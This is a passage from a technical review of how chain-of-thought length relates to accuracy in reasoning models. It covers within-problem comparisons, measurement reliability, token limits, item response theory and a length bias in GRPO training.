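With few attempts per problem, noise in the average lengths pulls the between slope toward the within slope. How far depends on how reliably an average over $k$ attempts measures the true average, the one that endless attempts would give. Reliability is the share of the variance in the observed averages that comes from real differences between problems:

$$\lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/k},$$

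where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true averages and $\sigma^2$ is the variance among attempts at the same problem. Grilli and Rampichini (2009), in *Measurement error in multilevel models with sample cluster means*, show that the between slope an analyst will observe is

$$b_B^{\text{obs}} = \lambda\,\beta_B + (1-\lambda)\,\beta_W,$$

where $\beta_B$ and $\beta_W$ are the true slopes. The within slope enters because the two averages come from the same attempts. If a problem's few attempts happen to be long, its average length is too high, and its average accuracy is off by the amount the within slope implies.

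If the true slopes are −0.0625 between problems and +0.333 within problems, as in the invented example, and reliability is 0.8, the observed between slope is $0.8(-0.0625)+0.2(0.333)=+0.017$, so its sign is reversed. An evaluator would think the model does slightly better on problems where it writes more, and would send the wrong problems to the more expensive model.

Four attempts per problem give a reliability of 0.8 when lengths vary as much within problems as between them, so 0.8 is not unusually low. Six attempts would make the slope negative again, but even sixteen would give only −0.039. Running more problems would not reduce this bias.

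The within slope is unaffected, which makes a correction possible. Grilli and Rampichini divide the observed difference between the slopes by $\lambda$, which the analyst can estimate from the lengths. Here the difference is $0.017-0.333=-0.317$. Dividing by $\lambda=0.8$ gives −0.396, and adding back the within slope gives a corrected between slope of −0.0625. The corrected estimate is noisier, so they suggest checking that the reduction in bias is worth the added noise. A cruder option is to take average length from half the attempts and average accuracy from the other half. The chance errors are then independent, so the slope shrinks toward zero but keeps its sign.

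Both remedies need the individual attempts. Averaging over repeats before the analysis discards the variation between them, as Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) warn in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Someone who has only the average for each problem can't calculate the reliability.

### Token limits

A token limit can by itself make length correlate with failure. An attempt that reaches the limit is among the longest, and the grader marks it wrong because it stops before giving an answer. In one test from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of responses, and accuracy did not come close to leveling off until the limit was 512.

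In the twelve-attempt example, a limit of 11,000 tokens would cut off the only successful attempt at the hard problem 1,000 tokens before its end, and the data would show an 11,000-token failure. The within slope would fall from 0.333 to 0.275, and conditional logit would drop the problem because every attempt at it would be wrong.

Token limits also affect some problems and models more than others. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) cut off a small model's answers to logic puzzles at 4,096 tokens, although the model often wrote far more without that limit, particularly on hard puzzles. In *LatentMD* (2026), a limit of 7,168 tokens cut off about 12–13% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash and none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The same limit cut off 19.2% of another Gemini model's responses, and the researchers excluded that model from their main analysis because its remaining responses were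 too different a sample.

Counting truncated attempts as wrong makes sense if the question is whether the model succeeds within a fixed budget, but leaving them out is better if the question is whether longer attempts are less often right. Selecting attempts by length alone doesn't bias a regression of correctness on length, although the result applies only to lengths below the limit. It does bias a regression of length on correctness, and it also biases the between-problem slope, because the averages for hard problems come from their shorter attempts. The best solution is to raise the limit and rerun the attempts.

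*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) handles truncation well by excluding responses that hit a length limit from its accuracy figures and reporting them separately. It counts as wrong two responses whose answers the grader could not read. Truncation does not fully explain why wrong answers tend to be long. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds the same pattern well below the maximum length in nearly all the models it tests.

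### Units of length

Different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can produce different token counts for the same text. This matters little when comparing one model's attempts with each other, but it can distort comparisons between models. If one tokenizer always produces 20% more tokens than another, taking logarithms of the lengths turns that difference into a constant, which an intercept for each model removes.

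Taking logarithms also gives more weight to problems whose trace lengths vary most relative to their average, like the easy one in the example. An analyst who uses log length in a hybrid model should average the logs for each problem, because using the log of the average length would mix the two slopes again.

### Substitutes for repeated attempts

Many datasets have one attempt per problem from each of several models. Treating different models' answers as repeated attempts holds the problem fixed but lets ability vary. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, tested more than 80 open models on four mathematics benchmarks and found that more capable models wrote longer traces on all four. In such data, longer traces could be correct more often on every problem because better models write more, even if length and correctness are unrelated among any one model's attempts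 at the same problem.

Another approach is to adjust for a measure of difficulty. Problem writers' own labels are the easiest to get but can be poor measures of difficulty. NIST found only a weak relationship between the writers' labels and how hard the questions were for 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. Cabrera and colleagues found that the failure rate had a correlation of only 0.28 with the length of the problem statement and 0.32 with the length of a human-written solution. Adjusting for measures like these leaves most of the confounding in place.

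The model's own pass rate, the share of its attempts that are right, is closer to the definition of difficulty. But calculating it requires repeated attempts, and an evaluator who has them can use fixed effects instead. Adding the pass rate to a pooled linear regression gives a length slope of

$$\frac{W_{xy}}{W_{xx}+(1-r_e^2)\,B_{xx}},$$

where $r_e$ is the correlation between the problems' average lengths and their pass rates. This has the same sign as the within slope but is closer to zero unless that correlation is perfect.

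Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analyzing tests, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that AI model $m$ solves problem $i$ depends only on the difference between its ability $\theta_m$ and the problem's difficulty $d_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - d_i.$$

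A problem that only the strongest models solve gets a high $d_i$. One attempt per model can be enough to estimate $d_i$ if there are many models. But $d_i$ is the same for every model, so, like a shared problem intercept, it can't account for a problem that is unusually hard for one model.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, by Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, uses this method with repeated runs from 32 models. The resulting difficulty estimates correlated at 0.55 with Codeforces ratings, 0.42 with MATH's official levels, and 0.56 with the number of clauses in logic puzzles. Removing any one model barely changed the order of the problems. But 43 of the 500 programming problems and 30 of the 500 mathematics problems went unsolved in every run by every model. The data can't put an upper limit on the difficulty of these problems, so their estimates depend on the statistical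 model's prior assumptions.

Grading mistakes also affect the ability scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest estimated ability of the 32 models in programming and logic, but in mathematics it ranked below a model with 7 billion parameters. An error in extracting its answers seems more likely than a real weakness in mathematics.

### Modeling accuracy and length together

Xu and colleagues add trace length to item response theory, borrowing from research on how long people take to answer test questions. For AI model $m$ and problem $i$,

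$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_m + c_i), \qquad \log(\text{length}) = \omega_i - \varphi_i s_m + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $c_i$ is the problem's easiness, and $\omega_i$ is the usual log length of its traces. Each model has an ability $\theta_m$ and a "speed" $s_m$, which is high if it writes short traces. The numbers $a_i$ and $\varphi_i$ determine how sharply the problem separates models by ability and by speed. Ability and speed can be correlated across models, so length provides information about ability. The estimated correlation was strongly negative on all four benchmarks.

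The extra information reduced the average prediction error to 0.183 on questions held out from the ability estimate, compared with 0.269 for ordinary item response theory. The benefit should shrink on tests with more questions, because in the formula Xu and colleagues derive for the precision of an ability estimate, length contributes a fixed amount, $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between ability and speed, while the contribution from answers grows with every question.

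But the joint model can't replace a same-problem comparison, because it assumes that the within slope for any one AI model and problem is zero. Under this assumption, once ability, speed and the properties of the problem are known, the length of a response gives no further information about whether it is right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that some models write long but mistaken traces on hard problems.

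Rewarding length can also produce odd rankings. On 30 competition problems, one Qwen model solved 15 with an average of 5,168 tokens and another solved 14 with an average of 5,922. The joint model ranked the second higher. A third model averaged 8,333 tokens under a limit of 10,240, which suggests the limit cut off many of its traces. Xu and colleagues call the limit generous because human solutions to MATH problems rarely exceed 1,000 tokens, but reasoning models often write far more than people.

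### Correcting another measure for length

Gjølbye and colleagues define the directness of a model's internal path as the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the length of the path. They had to remove the effect of trace length on directness. For each model, they averaged directness over five runs of each problem, predicted that average from the log of the average trace length, and correlated the residuals with Rasch difficulty.

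On Codeforces, correcting for trace length changed the median correlation between problem difficulty and path directness from −0.73 to +0.41 for six reasoning models. Their paths were less direct on harder problems, but more direct than trace length would predict. For comparable models without reasoning training, the corrected median was −0.04. The difference between the two groups was smaller in mathematics, at +0.05 for the reasoning models against −0.11 for the others, and almost disappeared in logic puzzles, at +0.26 against +0.24.

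The pattern of results across models depends on how length is corrected for. Replacing the log of length with its inverse square root gave nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.96 with the log-length results. That correlation fell to about zero when using logs of both directness and length, and to −0.62 when comparing traces of similar length. The gap between reasoning and ordinary models on Codeforces remained under all four corrections, so it is more believable than the exact figure for any one model.

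All of these correlations are between problems, because Gjølbye and colleagues averaged each problem's runs before computing them. Adjusting for average length does not make them same-problem comparisons. The adjustment also removes any effect that difficulty has on directness through trace length, so the corrected correlation has a narrower meaning than the raw one.

One model had 30 runs per problem, so it could be used to check whether five were enough. The corrected correlation was +0.51 with all 30 runs and averaged +0.44 with random sets of five. About 80% of the variance in directness was between problems, which by the earlier formula gives a five-run average a reliability of 0.95. The correlation dropped more than that reliability would suggest, probably because the correction removes much of the real variation between problems and leaves the noise.

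### A reporting checklist

A study that compares attempts at the same problem should report:

- the number of problems, the number of attempts at each, and whether the attempts come from one model or several;
- for each model, how many problems have both right and wrong attempts;
- any linear within slope both with and without the problems whose outcomes are uniform;
- the reliability of the average lengths, if it gives a between slope;
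- the token limit, the share of attempts that reached it on easy and hard problems, and how the analysis treats them;
- the tokenizer and whether length is in tokens or logs;
- the source of any difficulty measure, and whether the attempts under study helped to produce it.

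## On the same problem, are longer chains of thought more often right?

Most studies that compare a model's attempts at the same problem find that longer chains of thought are less often right. The evidence comes mainly from open-weight models answering mathematics questions. The strength of the relationship depends on the model and on how often the model solves the problem.

### Ten models and 498 questions

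Feng and colleagues made the broadest same-problem comparison. They tested ten reasoning models, all from 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained on its outputs, three Qwen 3 models, two open-weight models from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. The questions were 300 American competition problems, 50 from each of six difficulty levels, and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each model wrote 16 traces per question. They measured trace length in characters, so differences between tokenizers did not affect the measurements.

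They found a negative correlation between deviations from the question averages for most models in both mathematics and science. Wherever a correlation was significant, the Bayesian random-intercept model discussed earlier gave a coefficient of the same sign. They present the correlations as shaded cells with stars for significance, so the signs are much easier to read than the sizes.

Their second measure was the share of a trace that is review, meaning text that rereads, checks, restates or abandons earlier work without moving forward. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, labeled the passages and agreed with the researchers on about 89% of the text in 30 traces they also labeled by hand. For most models, a larger share of review went with lower accuracy on the same question. The exception was Claude 3.7, whose mathematics traces were more often right when they contained more review.

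The sampling method may have contributed to these correlations. Feng and colleagues spread the 16 attempts over four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. If a higher temperature makes traces both longer and less accurate, it will produce a negative correlation within questions. Subtracting question averages doesn't remove this correlation, but comparing attempts at the same question and temperature would. Claude 3.7 allowed only one temperature, so its results don't have this problem, but one model isn't enough to tell whether that is why it differs from the others.

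The negative correlations were most consistent on the three hardest levels of the competition problems. On easier levels the results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models were occasionally more accurate when they wrote or reviewed more. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can solve an easy question in many ways, so the form of the trace matters less. But easy questions provide less data, because a model rarely fails them. At the easiest level, fewer than 100 traces came from questions that a model answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, which is about six questions out of 50. Feng and colleagues left that level out. A nonsignificant correlation on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that the slope is zero.

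### The failed-step fraction

Feng and colleagues suspected that length and review were stand-ins for something else, namely how much of a trace the model spends on attempts that it later gives up. To measure this, they had Claude 3.7 turn each trace into a graph. Each reasoning step is a node, and an arrow connects it to any later step that uses its result. Claude also marked each node as successful or failed. The failed-step fraction is

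$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed steps}}{\text{number of all steps}}.$$

A trace with 16 steps, four of them in abandoned branches, has an FSF of 0.25. A step counts as "failed" if the model abandoned its branch, so a trace can have an FSF of zero and still end in a wrong answer if the model makes a mistake and never backtracks.

On the same question, traces with a lower FSF were more often right for all ten models, even Claude 3.7, in both subjects. Neither length nor review was as consistent. The position of the first failed step in the graph had little or no relationship with accuracy. In mathematics, nearly all the models were more accurate when the shortest path from the question to the answer had more steps. Right answers therefore tended to come from shorter traces with more steps on the direct path to the answer.

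Feng and colleagues analyzed each measure separately, so their correlations can't show whether length still predicts accuracy among traces with the same FSF. The labels are also less certain than those for review. All the graphs were valid code, but that doesn't make the failed steps correct, and the only human check that Feng and colleagues report is for the review labels. Claude did not know the right answers. It did read each trace to the end, however, and a trace that ends in confusion may make its earlier steps look like failures. (Feng and colleagues also selected and edited traces to test whether abandoned branches cause wrong answers.)

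### Is there a best length?

A single correlation can miss a curved relationship between length and accuracy, so Su and colleagues also sorted the ten responses to each question from shortest to longest and averaged accuracy at each rank. Every rank contains one response to every question, so differences between ranks can't come from question difficulty. On MATH, one of their two small models was most accurate with its shortest responses and the other with its second-shortest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy peaked at the second-shortest responses for one model and the fourth-shortest for the other. In all four cases, accuracy fell at higher ranks.

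Part of that fall probably comes from the limit of 8,000 tokens per response. Wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many of the longest responses must have approached or hit the limit. For about 5% of questions with one model and 10% with the other, the second-longest response was right and the longest was wrong. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that further reasoning can spoil a correct answer, but the pattern doesn't show this, because the longest response is a separate attempt and not a continuation of the second-longest.

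He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, used more attempts and a limit twice as high. They sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MATH500, a 500-question subset of MATH. They then standardized the length $L$ of each response against the correct responses to the same question:

$$z = \frac{L - \text{mean length of correct responses}}{\text{standard deviation of their lengths}}.$$

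A $z$ of 1 means a response is one standard deviation longer than the typical correct response to that question. On questions a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked at a $z$ of about zero or slightly below and fell on both sides. On easier questions, accuracy was high at almost every length but dropped slightly for very long responses. On harder questions, it was low at every length. Two Gemma 4 models and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gave broadly similar curves, though some were less clear.

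The peak depends on very few questions. He and colleagues report how many questions were easy and how many were hard for each model. Subtracting these from the total leaves only 20 to 36 partly solvable questions of the 500 in MATH, depending on the model, and 25 to 82 of the 1,319 in GSM8K. Comparing responses with the average of the correct ones also creates a slight peak by itself, because a set of responses lies closer to its own average than other responses do. This artifact should be small, because each partly solvable question has at least 17 correct responses among its 64 attempts.

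The curves for easy and hard questions are flat partly because the same change in odds moves accuracy less when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. Suppose that unusually long responses have half the odds of success on every question. A success rate of 50% then falls to 33%, but 95% falls only to 90%, and 5% to about 3%. On a graph of accuracy, length would seem to matter only for the middle group, although the relationship in log-odds is the same for all three. Many questions can't show any relationship, because the model solved between 72% and 94% of the easy questions on all 64 attempts. He and colleagues have shown where length goes with a large difference in accuracy, but not that the underlying relationship is absent elsewhere.

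### The inverted-U claim

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *When More is Less* that accuracy first rises and then falls as a chain of thought gets longer, so that every combination of model and task has an optimal length. Their explanation is that splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

In their simplest version, a problem needs $T$ operations and the model solves it in $N$ steps. At each step the model has to pick the right sub-question, which goes wrong with probability $T/C$, and then answer it, which goes wrong with probability $T/(NM)$. Here $C$ is the largest task that the model's training prepared it for, and $M$ is how many operations it can handle in one step. The answer is right only if every step succeeds, so for some constant $\alpha$,

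$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $T/C = 0.02$ and $T/M = 1$, accuracy is 24% with two steps, 30% with six and 24% again with twenty. The best number of steps rises with task difficulty $T$ and falls with model strength $M$.

The formula describes reasoning models poorly because it has no separate term for checking or correcting earlier work, and under it one wrong step always ruins the answer. In the 30 traces that Feng and colleagues labeled by hand, 64% of the text was review.

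Wu and colleagues found the predicted curve in small models they trained from scratch on addition problems. A control token told the model how many additions to do in each step. On problems with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with five steps and 68% with 24. Difficulty can't explain this difference. But the experimenters chose the lengths, so the result doesn't describe the lengths a model produces when left alone.

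Their evidence from larger models is weaker. They sampled 60 solutions to each of 30 hard MATH questions from ordinary Qwen2.5 models, using worked examples of three levels of complexity to vary the number of steps. For each model, they grouped the solutions by length and found the most accurate group. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. But as they note in an appendix, the questions differ between length groups, so the comparison isn't within problems, and the long groups may contain harder questions. The same is true of their finding that the largest model was up to 40 percentage points less accurate at its longest lengths than at its best length.

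Another of their analyses does treat each question separately. It finds the most accurate length for each of 100 questions and correlates it with how often the model failed that question. The correlation was 0.57 for the smallest Qwen model and between 0.30 and 0.47 for four others. This still isn't evidence of a curve. Each question has 60 solutions spread over many lengths, so some length will come out best by chance even if length and accuracy are unrelated. If the model solves a question once in 60 attempts, the "optimal length" is the length of that one success. Models tend to write more on harder questions, so lucky successes would also be longer there, which could produce a positive correlation without any optimal length.

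The same-problem evidence for an inverted U in reasoning models comes from Su and colleagues and from He and colleagues. In both studies accuracy peaks at short or medium lengths, so most of Su and colleagues' curve slopes downward.

### Do harder problems get longer traces?

Across problems, chains of thought get longer with difficulty only up to a point. Su and colleagues tested two models on MATH questions. The stronger model averaged 1,691 tokens on questions that both models always solved and 2,833 on questions that only it always solved. It averaged 6,646 tokens on questions that the weaker model always failed but it solved at least once, and only 5,846 on questions that both always failed. The token limit can't easily explain this drop. A company that used average length to decide which problems to send to a better model would rank some hopeless problems below difficult but solvable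 ones.

Models can also write long traces on questions that need little reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) estimates the shortest reasoning a model needs to answer correctly, and concludes that trace length is a poor measure of a benchmark's difficulty. Several models needed little or no written reasoning to answer many of the questions that drew long traces.

*Performative Thinking?* questions whether length reflects difficulty at all. It describes a model of about 380 million parameters trained on A\* search steps for 500,000 mazes, each 30 by 30 cells. The paper defines a maze's difficulty as the number of steps A\* needs. The model solved 80% of new mazes from the generator used in training, and its traces on these mazes tended to be longer when A\* needed more steps. On mazes from other generators, the relationship was weak or absent. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), which uses the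 same setup, reports a correlation of 0.02 on one unfamiliar type of maze.

The most striking test used 100 grids with no walls. These are trivial for A\*, but the model found a valid path in only five and sometimes kept writing up to its limit of 32,000 tokens. Because it failed nearly all of them, these grids were among the hardest problems for this model, so long traces are to be expected. The researchers instead read the traces as excessively long for the easiest problems. The experiment shows that trace length need not follow the amount of computation a problem requires. It doesn't show that length is unrelated to the model's own chance of failing, and because it compares different mazes, it provides no evidence about the within-problem slope.

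The choice of correlation also matters in these experiments. For a model trained on a different type of maze, *Beyond Semantics* reports an ordinary correlation of 0.197 between the model's trace length and that of A\*, but a rank correlation of 0.509. A few very long traces can greatly reduce the ordinary correlation while barely affecting the rank correlation.

### Behaviors other than length

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o look for nine behaviors, such as correcting a mistake or admitting doubt, in 15,282 traces from 15 models on six benchmarks. They define a behavior's "lift" as the accuracy of traces that contain it minus the accuracy of traces that don't. Reasoning models corrected themselves, tested hypotheses and expressed uncertainty far more often than ordinary models, yet these three behaviors had the lowest lifts. Nyandwi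 and colleagues call this mismatch the Amplification-Lift Gap.

Their main results pool different questions and models, so difficulty can confound them. In a separate check, they had two versions of Qwen3-4B each write eight traces per question for 250 MATH questions, then compared the accuracy of traces with and without each behavior on the same question. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

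| Behavior | Pooled, all language models | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expressed uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that the pattern persists within questions. It does for the ordinary version, but for the reasoning version the negative result for uncertainty disappears, and self-correction comes close to calibrated confidence, the behavior with the highest lift. The gap looks considerably smaller there, but difficulty may not account for all of the change, because the check covers only one model family and one benchmark.

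The figures for calibrated confidence are hard to trust in any column. GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it judged whether a trace's confidence matched the strength of its reasoning, and a judge who knows an answer is wrong can easily call its confidence excessive. Language-model traces labeled as calibrated were right 99.6% of the time, and those without the label 20.0%. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't remove this bias. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that the label is rare on lucky guesses (right answers with flawed reasoning), but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses.

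The positive result for self-correction and Feng and colleagues' negative result for review could both hold, because the measures differ. A trace counts as self-correcting after one successful correction, while the share of review grows each time the model goes back over its work. A model could easily be more accurate in traces with one correction and less accurate in traces with twenty.

### The size of the slope and how much it varies

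These studies measure length in characters, ranks, standard deviations and steps, so their results don't combine into a single slope. Differences in average length, such as the gaps of more than 5,000 tokens in *ShorterBetter*, give a rough idea of the effect's size. *SEER* (2025) took three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and ran each many times on two programming problems. On the easier one, failed attempts were on average 2.4 to 3 times as long as successful ones. On the harder one, the smallest model's median failed attempt was only 14% longer than its median success. Two problems are too few to generalize from, but they show how much the gap can vary between problems.

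There is less evidence outside mathematics and programming. *Stands to Reason* (2025) found no consistent relationship between length and accuracy when models had to recognize idioms, but it pooled all the items, so accuracy could still rise or fall with length within individual items.

It is difficult to establish whether longer responses are more accurate on a single problem. As part of a training method, He and colleagues split 16 responses to each question into a shorter and a longer half and recorded which half was more accurate. When the halves differed in accuracy, a random eight of the 16 responses showed the same direction only about 74% of the time, and a random four about 51%, with the rest being ties or reversals. An evaluator with ten attempts per problem can estimate an average slope over many problems but shouldn't classify individual problems by whether longer attempts do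 better or worse.

For the reasoning models in these studies, longer attempts at the same mathematics problem are most likely less accurate on average, with the clearest evidence on problems that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Token limits and mixed temperatures probably exaggerate this relationship in some studies, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. *Re²* and Feng and colleagues find the same pattern with different models and sampling methods, and He and colleagues see accuracy fall among long responses at a single temperature and with a generous token limit. The relationship can flatten or reverse among the shortest attempts, and it may depend on what the attempts contain. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy for Qwen3-4B shrank to about zero among traces that followed the same plan.

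## Do wrong answers come from the extra length or from what the extra text contains?

Experiments so far suggest that wrong answers come mostly from what the extra text contains, rather than from its length. When a model's short and long attempts at a problem follow the same plan, the long ones are right almost as often. Adding text with no reasoning in it also changes accuracy very little. But no experiment has completely separated length from content.

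Attempts at the same problem still differ in the model's approach. Suppose a model picks a good plan for a problem 60% of the time. Attempts with the good plan take 3,000 or 5,000 tokens, equally often, and 90% succeed at either length. Attempts with the bad plan take 9,000 or 11,000 tokens, equally often, and 20% succeed at either length. For a given plan, length makes no difference to accuracy. Yet a fixed-effects regression would show accuracy falling by about 10 percentage points for each extra thousand tokens, because attempts with the bad plan are longer.

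The plan is a confounder at the level of the attempt. An error can also cause the extra length. An early mistake may produce conflicting results, and the model may then keep writing as it tries to reconcile them.

### Five explanations for long failures

| Explanation | How it works | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong start | A bad plan makes the model search for longer and succeed less often | Length hardly matters among attempts with the same plan, and going back to before the wrong turn helps |
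| More chances of error | Every added step can go wrong | Longer attempts do worse even with the same plan |
| Uncertainty | When no next step is clearly best, the model writes more and fails more | Signs of doubt go with failure even among attempts of equal length |
| Token limit | A limit cuts off long attempts, and the grader marks them wrong | The gap disappears when the limit is high enough |
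| Training | Training penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones | The gap shrinks when the penalty no longer depends on length |

More than one of these could be true of the same model. The token limit is the easiest to check. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of a small DeepSeek model to write at different average lengths. The versions that wrote the most were less accurate than those that wrote a moderate amount. Doubling the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens did not change this, and most responses that ran past the lower limit also ran past the higher one.

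Uncertainty is harder to test. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) counted "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" that tend to appear where the model could easily have continued differently. For two reasoning models, the count had a median rank correlation above 0.8 with trace length across ten datasets, and in one of them it predicted correctness about as well as length did. But longer traces contain more of almost every common word, so a raw count can't separate doubt from length.

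The number of hedging words per thousand characters is a better measure. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* uses it in a regression that adjusts for the problem, the AI model and the length of the trace. On visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.44 more hedging words per thousand characters than right ones. On another set of tasks the estimate was 0.82, but its standard error was just as large. Both estimates also compare traces from different models. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared one reasoning model's attempts at the same question, those that expressed doubt were right as often as those that didn't. A wrong start could also produce doubt, so even a clear result would not show whether the doubt led to the wrong answer.

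### How training can favor long wrong answers

Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning: the model answers a question, a program grades the answer, and training makes the tokens of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less likely. DeepSeek trained its R1 models with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives response $i$, with reward $R_i$, an "advantage" of

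$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

It then divides the advantage by the response's length $L_i$, so each token gets a weight of $A_i/L_i$.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this division biases length. Take a group with two right responses (reward 1) and two wrong ones (reward 0). The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the wrong responses have 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, the weights on their tokens are

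$$-\frac{1}{2{,}000} \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{1}{8{,}000}.$$

Training therefore discourages each token of the short wrong answer four times as strongly. Among right answers, the same division reinforces the shorter one more strongly. Over many updates, right answers should become shorter and wrong ones longer.

*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) derives the same ratio for a vision model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to receive a positive advantage, so the bias pushed the model toward listing too few objects.

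Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's length and drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained a small Qwen model with each algorithm. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the improvement in reward slowed. Wrong answers on the test questions were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO changes two things, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Liu and colleagues also found the length division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula does not include it, so a model can have this bias even if its developers never used GRPO.

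Devic and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model both ways and tested it on trivia questions. The table gives response lengths in characters.

| Training | Right, mean | Wrong, mean | Right, median | Wrong, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 795 | 2,846 | 631 | 836 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1,003 | 1,314 | 921 | 1,093 |

With Dr. GRPO, the gap in mean length between wrong and right answers is 85% smaller, but the gap in median length is only 16% smaller. The length division seems mainly to produce a few extremely long wrong answers, while the typical wrong answer is somewhat longer than the typical right one under either algorithm. These figures combine answers to different questions, so difficulty may explain some of the remaining gap.

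The bias should matter most when a model's responses to the same question vary widely in length. Nohara and colleagues found this variation in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the standard deviation of lengths for a question averaged 1.1 times the mean, compared with 0.45 times for a distilled DeepSeek model. When they trained the Qwen model with GRPO's averaging, its wrong responses were much longer than its right ones.

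*RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes the longer outputs to the wrong answers, because a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues instead that the length bias matters little in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. That balance could keep the average length steady, but it wouldn't stop right answers from getting shorter while wrong ones get longer.

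Training bias can't be the whole explanation, because length also predicts errors in models that never had reasoning training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models, including two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on and off. On open-ended mathematics, length predicted correctness about equally well in both modes, and the strongest result in the study came from a model without reasoning training. The Qwen3 comparison gives only limited evidence about the effect of training, because both modes use the same trained weights. Problem difficulty also contributes to these results, because the study ranks attempts at different problems.

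### Attempts that follow the same plan

Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid test the wrong-start explanation most directly in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions. They paired a model's short attempt at a question with another of its attempts that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. They then subtracted the short attempts' accuracy from the long attempts' accuracy.

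A Qwen model read both traces with the numbers hidden and judged whether their plans matched. On GSM8K, a program first checked that both traces did the same kinds of arithmetic in the same order. This check doesn't work for the algebra in MATH500, so the MATH500 result depends entirely on the judge. Wang and Reid therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 rejudge 6,065 of the MATH500 pairs, including every pair with one right and one wrong attempt, since only those pairs can move the difference away from zero.

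The table shows the differences on MATH500 in percentage points, with confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Models | Qwen judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled models | +1.9 (+1.0 to +2.7) | +3.2 (+2.2 to +4.3) |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to −0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to +2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

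For the independently trained reasoning models, writing at least 50% more on the same plan was associated with a drop in accuracy of about half a percentage point. The drop should have been larger if every extra step added a substantial risk of error. The distilled DeepSeek models were more accurate when they wrote more, but other models trained from the same base with the same teacher and recipe were not, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to something peculiar to DeepSeek's released weights. The result for models without reasoning training depends on which judge is used.

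Wang and Reid contrast these small differences with a raw correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy for Qwen3-4B. They conclude that the apparent harm from length came from harder attempts that needed a different plan. The two figures are hard to compare directly, because the −0.252 is a correlation for one model and the −0.5 is a difference in accuracy averaged over 13 models. They also don't say whether they removed question averages before calculating the correlation, so some of it may come from hard questions rather than bad plans.

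The difference would also be small if most pairs had two right attempts or two wrong ones. Suppose only one attempt is right in just 4% of pairs, and it is the short one in 56% of those. The overall difference would be about −0.5 percentage points, even though the short attempt has a clear advantage in the pairs where only one attempt is right.

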